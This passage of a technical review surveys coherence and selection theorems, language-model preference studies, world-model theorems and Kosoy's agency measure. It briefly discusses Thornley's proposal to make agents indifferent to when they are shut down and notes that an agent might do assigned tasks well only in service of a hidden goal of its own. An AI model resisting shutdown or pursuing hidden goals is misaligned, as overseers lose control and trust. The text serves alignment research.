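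Wentworth's *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021) adds that the probabilities in a von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery come from whoever sets up the model and need not be the agent's own. He prefers theorems that recover probabilities from behaviour, as traders do when they work out the probabilities of future share prices implied by option prices. For example, an agent that will pay up to 70p for a ticket worth £1 if a bridge is open, and will sell the same ticket for anything more, is treating the bridge as 70% likely to be open. Wentworth would also like to be able to say in what sense a bacterium approximates an expected-utility maximizer and a rock doesn't.

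None of the theorems settles the embedding, since the robot with the table is as coherent as the one that calculates.

### Shah's twitching robot

Rohin Shah thinks the conclusion is weaker than it looks even where the assumptions hold. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he constructs the kind of utility function Kosoy describes, which rewards following a given policy exactly. For a deterministic policy, U(h, a) is 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so it maximizes U. This holds even for a robot that only twitches, or an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A". It is hard to say what exploiting the twitching robot would mean, since it doesn't seem to want anything.

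The construction doesn't contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Most of the theorem's conditions concern lotteries, and an observer who sees only which history occurred never sees the agent choose between lotteries. That leaves the requirement that the agent's preferences be transitive, which any sequence of choices can meet if "outcome" means the whole history of the world. The robot that pays to go from bay to bay may value the tour itself. If so, it isn't being exploited, any more than a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

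To get a prediction, one has to restrict what the agent can care about. If the robot's utility depends only on which bay it is in and how much money it has left, the tour is a pure loss. Shah later gave an example of such an assumption in his comments on Wentworth's post: there is some resource, such as money, that the agent doesn't value for itself. (Kosoy's measure of agency deals with contrived utility functions in another way, by penalizing complexity.)

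Defenders of the coherence argument reply that training supplies the restriction. Reinforcement learning usually rewards results, so a policy that wastes energy going in circles scores lower, even if one can describe it as preferring histories in which it does so. This is probably true of training on tasks, but it is a fact about how people train AI. It also already implies most of the conclusion, because a system trained to produce results is likely to act as if it cared about them. Shah expects people to build goal-directed systems, but he argues that the theorem isn't the reason to expect this.

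### Grace's reply

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks Shah's argument misses how coherence matters. A theorem can make twitching less likely without ruling it out. An agent whose behaviour looks coherent may also be incoherent given its actual preferences.

Grace imagines two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy sitting there, while the couple in the second can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, an AI assistant might buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accept $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes the owner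 can't attend. Perhaps the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently from one purchase to the next, it has a reason to change.

The pressure to change could come from the agent itself, from the designers or selection process that produced it, or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace expects the changed agent to resemble the original, with less conflict among its preferences. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is unlikely to start caring strongly about one particular sequence of trades. An agent that works for something on some days and against it on others gets little done, so a more coherent agent would usually also be more goal-directed in Shah's sense.

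Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to make people's choices consistent in the Allais paradox. The reply also assumes that the agent has internal preferences distinct from its behaviour, which the theorems don't establish. Grace acknowledges that the arguments don't obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences. We would therefore need to know whether a trained network has preferences, and what form they take, before we could tell whether it is under this pressure from within. Selection from outside doesn't require internal preferences, but it does require a process that penalizes waste, which brings back Shah's extra assumption.

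### Incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection. Thornley denies the usual argument's premise that some theorem proves agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, doesn't involve strategies or losses. The complete class theorem does start from dominance, but it assumes that the agent has a single scale of payoffs, so it can't show that an agent must have one. One commenter thought the paper's title was plainly wrong and wanted a more compelling case against completeness.

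Completeness is the easiest condition to give up. Suppose a traveller has no preference between a week in Lisbon and a week in Oslo. If the traveller is indifferent, adding €50 to the Lisbon trip would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, their preferences are incomplete.

An agent with a gap in its preferences can avoid this kind of exploitation by following Thornley's rule, which forbids choosing an option that is worse than one the agent turned down earlier. Without the rule, a traveller who holds the Lisbon trip with €50 could swap it for Oslo, since neither is better, then swap Oslo for Lisbon *without* the €50 for the same reason, and so lose €50. Under the rule, the traveller refuses the second swap and goes to Oslo. The traveller's preferences are still just as incomplete, but the traveller loses nothing. Sami Petersen later worked out a formal version for agents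 that face a sequence of choices. The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down.

Thornley hopes to use such gaps for safety, because an agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one wouldn't give up anything to change when it is shut down.

Wentworth arrived at a similar kind of agent after he tried to apply coherence theorems to financial markets and failed. For example, Ann and Bo might own a shop and change its business plan only if one of them gains and neither loses. Ann values plan P at 5 and plan Q at 3, Bo values P at 3 and Q at 5, and both value the current plan at 2. They will adopt whichever new plan somebody proposes first and then stay with it. If they have adopted P, raising Bo's value for Q to 6 won't make them switch, so the shop isn't merely indifferent between the two plans. But nobody can pump money out of it, because a series of changes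 that each benefit one owner and harm neither can't return to its starting point.

The shop's choices depend on its internal state, which is the plan already in force. The standard theorems implicitly assume that an agent has no internal state, but trained networks often do. Wentworth argues that allowing internal state leads to *Pareto optimality* over several utility functions, meaning that no available change would raise one of them without lowering another. On this view, an agent's goal assigns each option several numbers, one for each "subagent". Wentworth reported in 2021 that this view matched human values surprisingly well.

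In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents of this kind miss out on available gains. Suppose Ann and Bo will receive one of two offers next week, with equal probability. The first would make Ann better off by 3 and Bo worse off by 1, and the second would do the reverse. If each has a veto, one of them will block whichever offer arrives. If they agree today to accept either offer, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. With enough agreements like this, the shop will act as if it had a single utility function that combined the two owners' utility functions.

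The example works because Ann and Bo can foresee the offers, agree about the probabilities and bind themselves in advance. An agent that can't do these things can't collect the gain. It is also unclear who would gain in the traveller's case, since the gap between Lisbon and Oslo need not come from two parties within the traveller. Wentworth and Lorell have identified a pressure towards completeness that may be strong in capable agents, because they are good at planning and commitment. They haven't shown that gaps must close, and a developer who wanted to keep the gaps could try to train against the pressure.

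In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy treats a coherence theorem as evidence for a model and is not much troubled by disputes over single assumptions. When a few natural conditions lead to one narrow mathematical object, she takes this to suggest that the object is worth studying. She doubts that anyone could give a watertight proof that expected utility is philosophically correct, and she gives more weight to the theories built on it, such as control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. Even useful departures from expected utility tend to lead back to it. *Quantilization*, in which an agent picks at random from the best few percent of its options instead of taking the best one, came out of work on a concrete problem, and theorists can still rewrite it in von Neumann and Morgenstern's terms.

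She points out that people recognize their irrational behaviour as irrational and usually change it when they learn about it. She takes this as a sign that the mistakes come from limited computation or noise, not from their fundamental preferences. This is a reasonable defence of expected utility as a model of ideal agents, but whether a given training run produces something close to that ideal is an empirical question.

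### Whether language models have coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

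The team then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Because the answers vary, each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose each half the time.

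The larger the model, the better a utility function predicted its choices. A model that answered at random would produce a preference cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

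Critics concentrated on the forced-choice format. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" whatever the order, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Some took this as a sign that the preferences were weak and overridden by irrelevant habits. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as indifference, because a model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time once the order is swapped, so the fitted utilities come out equal. Critics also objected that a forced choice measures what a model says and may not predict what it would do. The team's robustness checks varied the language, wording and labels, but they don't answer this objection because every variation was still a question about preferences.

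The format also can't detect the preference gaps that interest Thornley, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" gives the same mixed answers whether it is indifferent or has no preference at all. Adding a small bonus to one option, like the traveller's €50, would distinguish the two cases. The team instead measured completeness by how decisive a model is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the word for the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. Both uses differ from von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

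Later work has partly confirmed the trend. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that more capable ones had fewer cycles on items from the question site Quora, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding the models that strongly favoured the option in one position left a correlation of −0.60 on one measure, but the correlation was no longer statistically significant on a second measure, which uses only the models' rank order. On items from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. The paper gives more weight to the figures for all the models because it counts position bias as incoherence, whereas Mazeika's team counts it as indifference. This choice considerably affects how coherent the weaker models look.

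*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a harder test. It arranges outcomes in 100 "ladders" of seven steps, each step a little more of the same thing, and has models compare the steps with other statements. If a model prefers a large donation to a small one, it should choose the large one at least as often against any fixed alternative. Across 16 model configurations, the models' choices generally moved in the right direction as the steps rose, but individual steps were often out of order. The models understood the ladders. Claude Opus 4.6 ordered the steps correctly 98.2% of the time when it compared them directly with each other, so these rankings contradicted its comparisons with outside statements. Searching for preference cycles among randomly chosen outcomes is probably a poor way to find this kind of failure, because most random outcomes are far apart in value.

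Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as coherent when answers vary. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two moral violations is worse, and sets two standards for whether their answers follow a ranking of seven principles. The weak standard requires a model to agree with the ranking at least half the time on every pair, and the strict one requires at least 90%. A model could easily meet only the weak standard.

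These studies provide evidence about whether trained models are coherent, but much less about whether selection against exploitable agents made them coherent. Training did not put the models through cycles of trades that left them worse off. A simpler explanation is that larger models have learned from their training text a more consistent picture of what people value. Mazeika's team suspects that overlapping training data similarly explains a related finding, that the utilities of larger models resemble each other.

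### Whether their mistakes are coherent

A model could have consistent opinions about parrots and still act erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail at tasks. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their average. The team's measure, *error-incoherence*, is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose a coding task has two tests. One agent always passes the first and fails the second. Another passes each test half the time, at random. Both have an average squared error of 0.5. The first agent's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second agent's error is half bias and half variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

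The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. When the team divided answers to the same question into longer and shorter ones, the longer answers were much more incoherent, although about equally accurate. The pattern therefore isn't just a result of hard questions taking longer.

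Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate each step of an optimizer minimizing a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so greater size did more to help them learn the right objective than to pursue it reliably. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts. An agent acting in the world can seldom average its attempts this way, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

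Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results count against the assumption that greater capability always brings coherence, but the models they tested date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Their measure also compares results with the *intended* goal. An agent could pursue some other goal with perfect coherence and still have high error-incoherence if it failed different tests each time as a side effect.

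The paper also mentions a limit that matters more for alignment. Its tasks had clear right answers, so the training objective was probably close to the intended one. The team worries that if developers reward the wrong thing, this mismatch would come to dominate the error as other kinds of error shrink with capability, leaving the model consistently wrong.

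## What good performance implies about world models

Savage's theorem lets an observer assign probabilities to any agent whose preferences are coherent enough, but those probabilities need not match the world. A robot with perfectly coherent preferences can still be badly mistaken about the bridge. Another line of selection theorems starts from competence rather than coherence, and concludes that an agent that does well at enough different tasks must hold accurate information about how its surroundings work, which researchers call a *world model*. This line began with a weak result in 1970, and its strongest results date from 2024 onwards.

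### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by the outcome's *entropy*, which is 0 bits if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

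Suppose a heater on high brings a room to 20 degrees in cold weather and 30 in mild weather, and on low brings it to 10 and 20. It can hold the room at 20 by running on high when it is cold and on low when it is mild. If its setting in cold weather were random, the temperature would vary. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that minimizes the entropy of the outcome always responds to a given state of the system with the same action. They called this mapping from states to actions a model of the system.

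But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that this shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic. The policy can even be constant. If a room is so well insulated that the low setting keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather, the best heater always runs on low, and under the theorem that counts as a model of the weather. The theorem also assumes that the regulator observes the state of the system directly, so there is nothing left for a model to infer.

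In 2021 Wentworth proposed a fix, the Gooder Regulator theorem. His regulator receives data and stores something about them in memory. It receives one of several possible tasks only later, when the data are gone.

For example, the delivery robot might observe the traffic in the morning but not learn the reward for taking the road until the afternoon. The reward for taking the bridge is 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed. The traffic makes an open bridge 65% likely on some mornings and 90% likely on others. If the road's reward is always 6, the robot should take the bridge either way, so it only needs to remember "bridge". If the road's reward is sometimes 8, then on those afternoons the robot should take the road at 65% and the bridge at 90%, so its memory has to distinguish the two mornings. If the road's reward can be anything from 0 to 10, any two different probabilities call for different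 choices at some reward, so the memory has to distinguish all the probabilities.

In general, if the later tasks vary enough, the smallest memory that allows the best choice in every task is equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's states. This is a much better reason to say the regulator has a model. But the memory doesn't have to list the probabilities. A robot that stored the morning's report word for word and did the calculation in the afternoon would perform just as well.

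Wentworth considers the bottleneck between data and task in the Gooder Regulator theorem somewhat artificial, and would like a version that includes the selection process. Training has to produce a single design for all the environments the system may face, but the finished system can respond to the one it is in. Selection should therefore favour systems that put off some decisions until the relevant data arrive. The theorem captures only part of this argument, and it applies only to optimal regulators.

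### What an agent's responses to change reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to enough changes in its environment and still do well.

A *causal model* has a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and gives the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. It also predicts the results of *interventions* (changes imposed from outside), which can't be predicted from correlations alone. Suppose a bridge is usually closed when a warning light is on. The light may trigger a barrier that closes the bridge, or an operator may turn on the light after closing the bridge. Switching the light on by hand would close the bridge only in the first case.

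In Richens and Everitt's setting, the agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect the rest of the environment. The delivery robot fits this setting because its choice of route doesn't open or close the bridge. The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent would have no use for a model. An experimenter can set any variable to a fixed value, change it by a rule that depends only on its own value, or choose at random among such interventions. The agent has a policy for each of these cases.

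In almost all environments, if all these policies are optimal, they determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's utility. The exceptions require an exact balance, such as a variable that changes how much delivery times vary but not their average.

The proof looks for the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's best choice changes. Suppose an experimenter switches the warning light on with probability q and otherwise holds the bridge open. The robot knows q but not which of the two has happened. Let p be the probability that the bridge is open after someone switches on the light by hand. With the road paying 6, the bridge's average advantage over the road is

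q(10p − 6) + (1 − q) × 4

If the robot switches from the bridge to the road at q = 0.5, the advantage must be 0 there, so p = 0.2. The experimenter can then repeat this with the light held off, this time mixing in a closed bridge, and might find a probability of 0.95. The two probabilities would be equal if the light were only a signal, so the light must affect the bridge.

Real agents aren't optimal, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents with some *regret*, meaning the expected utility they lose compared with the best policy. An observer can then recover an approximate causal model, which may leave out weak causal links. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out a low-regret policy for each intervention.

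The theorem makes the strong assumption that an agent can cope with every mixture of interventions. An agent competent in a narrower range of conditions may not need the right model. For example, the medical AI that Bellot, Richens and Everitt described could have had either of two models, because its training population never included patients whose blood pressure was fixed.

### What an agent's choices between goals reveal

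In their 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. The agent's actions can now change the environment, which has a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state the environment is in and can get it from any state to any other. A *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error.

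The simplest goals are to reach some state, or take some action, now, at the next time step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its *depth* is the number of simple goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to judge which alternative is more likely to succeed, so an observer can learn something about that judgement from its choice.

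A *goal-conditioned agent* is a policy that takes a goal as an extra input. The agent in the theorem is deterministic and has a *failure rate* δ for goals up to depth n. For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. If the best possible policy achieves a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 achieves it at least 40% of the time.

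The procedure for recovering a transition probability uses only either-or goals. Suppose the delivery robot gets across a windy footbridge on 70% of its attempts, and an observer wants to find this figure from the robot's choices. Each goal the observer gives it is *either* to flash the left light and then get across at most k times in ten attempts, *or* to flash the right light and then get across more than k times. After each attempt the robot returns to the start. It can't affect how many attempts succeed, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative, and the light shows its choice.

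| k | Chance of at most k crossings | Chance of more than k | Best choice | Choices open to a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k | More than k |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than k | Either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k | Either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k | At most k |

As the observer raises k from 0, a perfect robot first flashes its left light at k = 7. The procedure subtracts 0.5 from that k and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of (7 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the robot would switch at k = 70, and the estimate would be 0.695.

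A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse alternative if its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. In general, if the true probability is P, the theorem guarantees that the error is no more than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because the light counts as one step and each attempt as two. For the robot with a failure rate of 0.5, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.2. To halve that error, the observer needs goals about four times as deep. The observer can still estimate the probability to within about 0.05 from an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, if that rate holds for goals of depth 2,001.

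The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the footbridge had a 1% chance of collapsing on each attempt, ten attempts would pass without a collapse about 90% of the time. A perfect robot would always bet on no collapses, and the procedure would record the risk as 0. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or a positive failure rate need not learn every unlikely transition, though some of these may be the ones people most want it to know about.

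Agents whose goals never extend beyond the next step don't need a world model. They only have to know which action is most likely to succeed, and the paper proves that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about how large the probabilities are.

The team tested a simpler version of the procedure in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. At a depth setting of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Deeper goals hardly helped with the 500-step agents, whose error was still 0.155 at a setting of 600, presumably because the procedure can't recover knowledge an agent never had.

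Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The procedure still worked well for agents with good *average* performance. But all these agents planned with an explicit model built from their experience, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can retrieve a model already known to be there. It doesn't test the more surprising implication that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one anyway.

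The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. Richens and colleagues conclude instead that, if their theorem applies, training an agent on rewards alone doesn't let developers avoid the difficulty of learning a world model. The agent may need less than a full causal model, however. If a warning light and a barrier always change in the same time step, a robot can achieve all its goals without knowing which controls the other. It needs to know this only if somebody starts switching the light by hand.

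### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained agents choose partly at random, and few can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. An agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best policy on the either-or goals, but its choices would give no information about the environment. The extension therefore requires a failure rate below one half, and under that condition the error still shrinks to zero as the goals get deeper.

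Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Each goal offers only two sequences of outcomes, such as three successes in a row or a single failure, whereas "at most 7 crossings in ten" covers a great many. A perfect robot at the footbridge prefers three successes to one failure, since 0.7³ is 0.343 and the chance of a failure is 0.3. But it prefers one failure to four successes, since 0.7⁴ is 0.240. From these two choices alone, an observer can tell that the probability of crossing lies between 0.68 and 0.72.

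When states are hidden, even a robot that sees exactly the same thing everywhere must reveal the transition probabilities through its choices. The goals are about the true states, which the robot can reach by wandering at random without ever knowing it has arrived, so it only has to get the first action right. Cifuentes points out that wandering works only because the goals have no deadline. If the goals were about observations instead, a robot that always saw the same thing could be optimal and know nothing about the world. That case is closer to a real agent's situation, since a real agent can only learn from what it observes.

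*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers what such an agent has to remember. In this version, the agent bets on whether it will observe a certain event if it takes certain actions. Suppose the robot passes a sign saying whether the bridge is open, then turns into a street that looks the same every day. The bridge is 90% likely to be open after one sign and 10% likely after the other. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, and its average chance of winning will be at least 44% below the best possible. A robot with lower regret than that must remember something about the sign.

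Simple bets reveal little about the probabilities an agent assigns. An agent that thinks an event 60% likely bets the same way as one that thinks it 90% likely, and Nayebi proves that even perfect betting can leave the probabilities undetermined. An evaluator can recover them by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance. Ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances are enough to recover a perfect agent's probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05.

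Nayebi's theorems also use average regret over a set of tasks instead of a regret limit that holds for every task. This makes them easier to apply to real systems, which usually do well on some tasks and badly on others. Their conclusion depends on the choice of tasks, because an agent can perform well without distinguishing between situations if its tasks don't require it to.

### Models that are accurate in places

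*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects to using a single failure rate for all goals. An agent that does 99% as well as the best policy at each step of a goal does about 37% as well over 100 steps, and less than 1% as well over 500. The paper proves that if goals can be arbitrarily deep, any imperfect agent eventually exceeds any fixed failure rate below 1. The proof covers deterministic agents that act only on the goal and the current state.

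This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns goals up to a given depth. But it weakens their conclusion that, for any failure rate below 1, an observer can recover the probabilities as accurately as desired by using deeper goals. That would require the failure rate to stay the same as the goals got deeper, and an imperfect agent of this kind can't maintain the same rate indefinitely.

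Lu and colleagues instead check one transition at a time. They give the agent goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and certify it if the agent's choices are consistent with the transition's true probability. At a depth of 100, their method guaranteed an error of at most 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the earlier theorem. In a maze of 625 cells, an agent took a nearly optimal route to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when the targets were a pen and paper placed at uncertified ones.

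This method's weakness is that the auditor needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, before certifying that the agent knows it. Lu and colleagues suggest getting this probability from a simulator or records of past interactions. That is feasible for a warehouse robot, but much harder for an agent that may know more about its environment than its auditors.

The paper also shows that, without such a check, an observer can mistake poor planning for false beliefs. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who assumes the agent is competent may then wrongly conclude that it believes this model.

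### What "contains a model" means

These theorems show that an observer can recover a model from an agent's policy, but not that some part of the agent is the model. Like the delivery robot with the two-entry table, the footbridge robot could look up in a table which light to flash for each value of k, and the observer would still recover 0.65. The information is spread over the table's entries, and the observer's procedure turns it into a probability.

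Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A network's activations produce its policy, so they must contain the information somewhere, but it could be scattered across them in a form that is hard to read. Nayebi's result on "informational modularity" has a similar limit. If an agent's tasks fall into separate groups, its memory must keep the distinctions that each group requires, but it need not keep them in separate places. These theorems also leave open whether planners and goals are separate parts of an agent.

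Interpretability researchers look directly for a localized world model. Arghal and colleagues used classifiers, called probes, to decode a language model's map of its grid. Combined with edits to the activations, probes can show where information is and whether the network uses it. But Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear how much of the world model was in the network and how much the probe learned itself. Their own procedure avoids that problem and needs no access to the weights. However, it may miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly when planning.

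We can also learn very little about an agent's goals from the theorems. Richens and colleagues compare their procedure with planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a model. Their procedure derives a model from a policy and a goal, so the observer must already know the goal.

If the observer is wrong about the goal, the recovered model may also be wrong. Suppose training has left the footbridge robot with a preference for its left light, so that it switches at k = 5 instead of 7. The observer would infer that its chance of crossing is 0.45, when the robot might know that it is 0.7. A large enough failure rate would allow for this error, but the observer can't tell from the choices alone whether the robot has a false belief or a different goal. An agent that did every assigned task well only because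 it suited some goal of its own would also meet the theorem's conditions.

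## Kosoy's measure of agency

The world-model theorems recover an agent's beliefs from its choices only if the observer already knows the agent's goal, but Vanessa Kosoy's measure requires only the agent's policy. A policy scores high if some goal would explain it well. Kosoy designed the measure to replace an older one, which scores a policy by how much reward it receives.

### Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure

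Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measure success by reward, as in reinforcement learning. The intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the description complexity of μ in bits, and each extra bit halves the weight of μ in the sum. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

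The chess computer Deep Blue has a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit regularities in many simple environments. But it does badly in a playground where resting at the bottom of a slide gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and then sliding down gives more than five times the reward of two rests. A program that plans two steps ahead would climb, and it scores higher in general. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximizes this same weighted sum.

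### The choice of machine

Description complexity depends on which *universal machine* runs the programs. A universal machine is an idealized computer that can run any program, and different machines are like different programming languages. The choice of machine matters little for description complexity. If a 300-bit program can translate from one machine to another, switching adds at most 300 bits, which is trivial for an object whose description takes a million bits.

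In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, complexity is in the exponent, so adding 300 bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by 2³⁰⁰. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, weight changes this large can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect can be without that restriction. For any computable policy, such as always driving by the road, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. Some universal machines result in a prior that puts almost all its weight on this environment. If the environment has 99% of the weight and the ordinary prior has 1%, the expected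 value of leaving the road is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI will therefore stay on the road as long as it expects more reward than that from staying. It will never discover its mistake, because the two possibilities look identical from the road.

Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. With a suitable machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, while an AIXI built for a different machine scores close to the minimum. Nobody would choose such a machine on purpose, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one.

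### The choice of reward

Kosoy's second criticism, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, is that the measure assumes one particular goal. The reward is part of what the agent perceives, so a robot that ignored it but was very good at collecting stamps could score no better than one that moved at random.

One could replace the reward with another utility function, but someone would have to choose it. Kosoy's earlier post, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, points out that very simple agents are optimal for some utility functions. For example, a brick is optimal if utility depends only on staying still, and it doesn't need a model of the world to stay still. The post suggests asking whether an agent is intelligent without specifying its utility function in advance.

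### A goal that costs less than the behaviour

Every policy is optimal for *some* prior and utility function, so the obvious definition, which calls a policy goal-directed if it is optimal for some such pair, includes every policy. To make a given policy optimal, one can choose either a utility function like the one Shah built for his twitching robot or a dogmatic prior.

Both tricks encode the policy in the utility function or the prior, which makes that utility function or prior complex. Kosoy therefore penalizes this complexity by requiring the policy to be much more complex than the prior and utility function together. A fixed limit on their complexity would be arbitrary, because complexity is only defined up to a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine. When the requirement is met, describing the system by its goal takes far fewer bits than describing its policy directly.

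This requirement also has a problem. An optimal policy can be described as "the best policy for this prior and this utility function", which is barely longer than the descriptions of the prior and the utility function. An optimal policy therefore seems unable to be much more complex than its goal.

Kosoy's first solution was to count computation as well as length. The rules of chess are short, and so is a program that searches every line of play to the end, but that program would never finish choosing its first move. In her measure, C, a program produces a circuit, which then chooses the actions. C is the sum of the program's length, the time and memory it needs to produce the circuit, and the time and memory the circuit needs to run. For a neural network, producing the circuit and running it correspond roughly to training the network and using it.

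The theorist has to choose a weight for each item. The measure uses the logarithms of times, because trying every combination of n bits takes about 2ⁿ steps and should count about as much as storing the right n bits.

A policy π then has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

if E(U | ζ, π′) ≥ E(U | ζ, π), then C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

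- E(U | ζ, π) is the expected utility of following π when the prior over environments is ζ. The "if" clause therefore selects every policy that does at least as well as π.
- C(π′) is the cost of such a policy, and C(U) is the cost of the utility function.
- ζ₀ is a standard prior that gives an environment less weight the more it costs to compute.
- D(ζ₀‖ζ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a charge in bits for using ζ instead of ζ₀. It is 0 if the two are the same, and infinite if ζ rules out something that ζ₀ allows.

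So g is the number of bits by which the cheapest equally good policy exceeds the prior and the utility function together.

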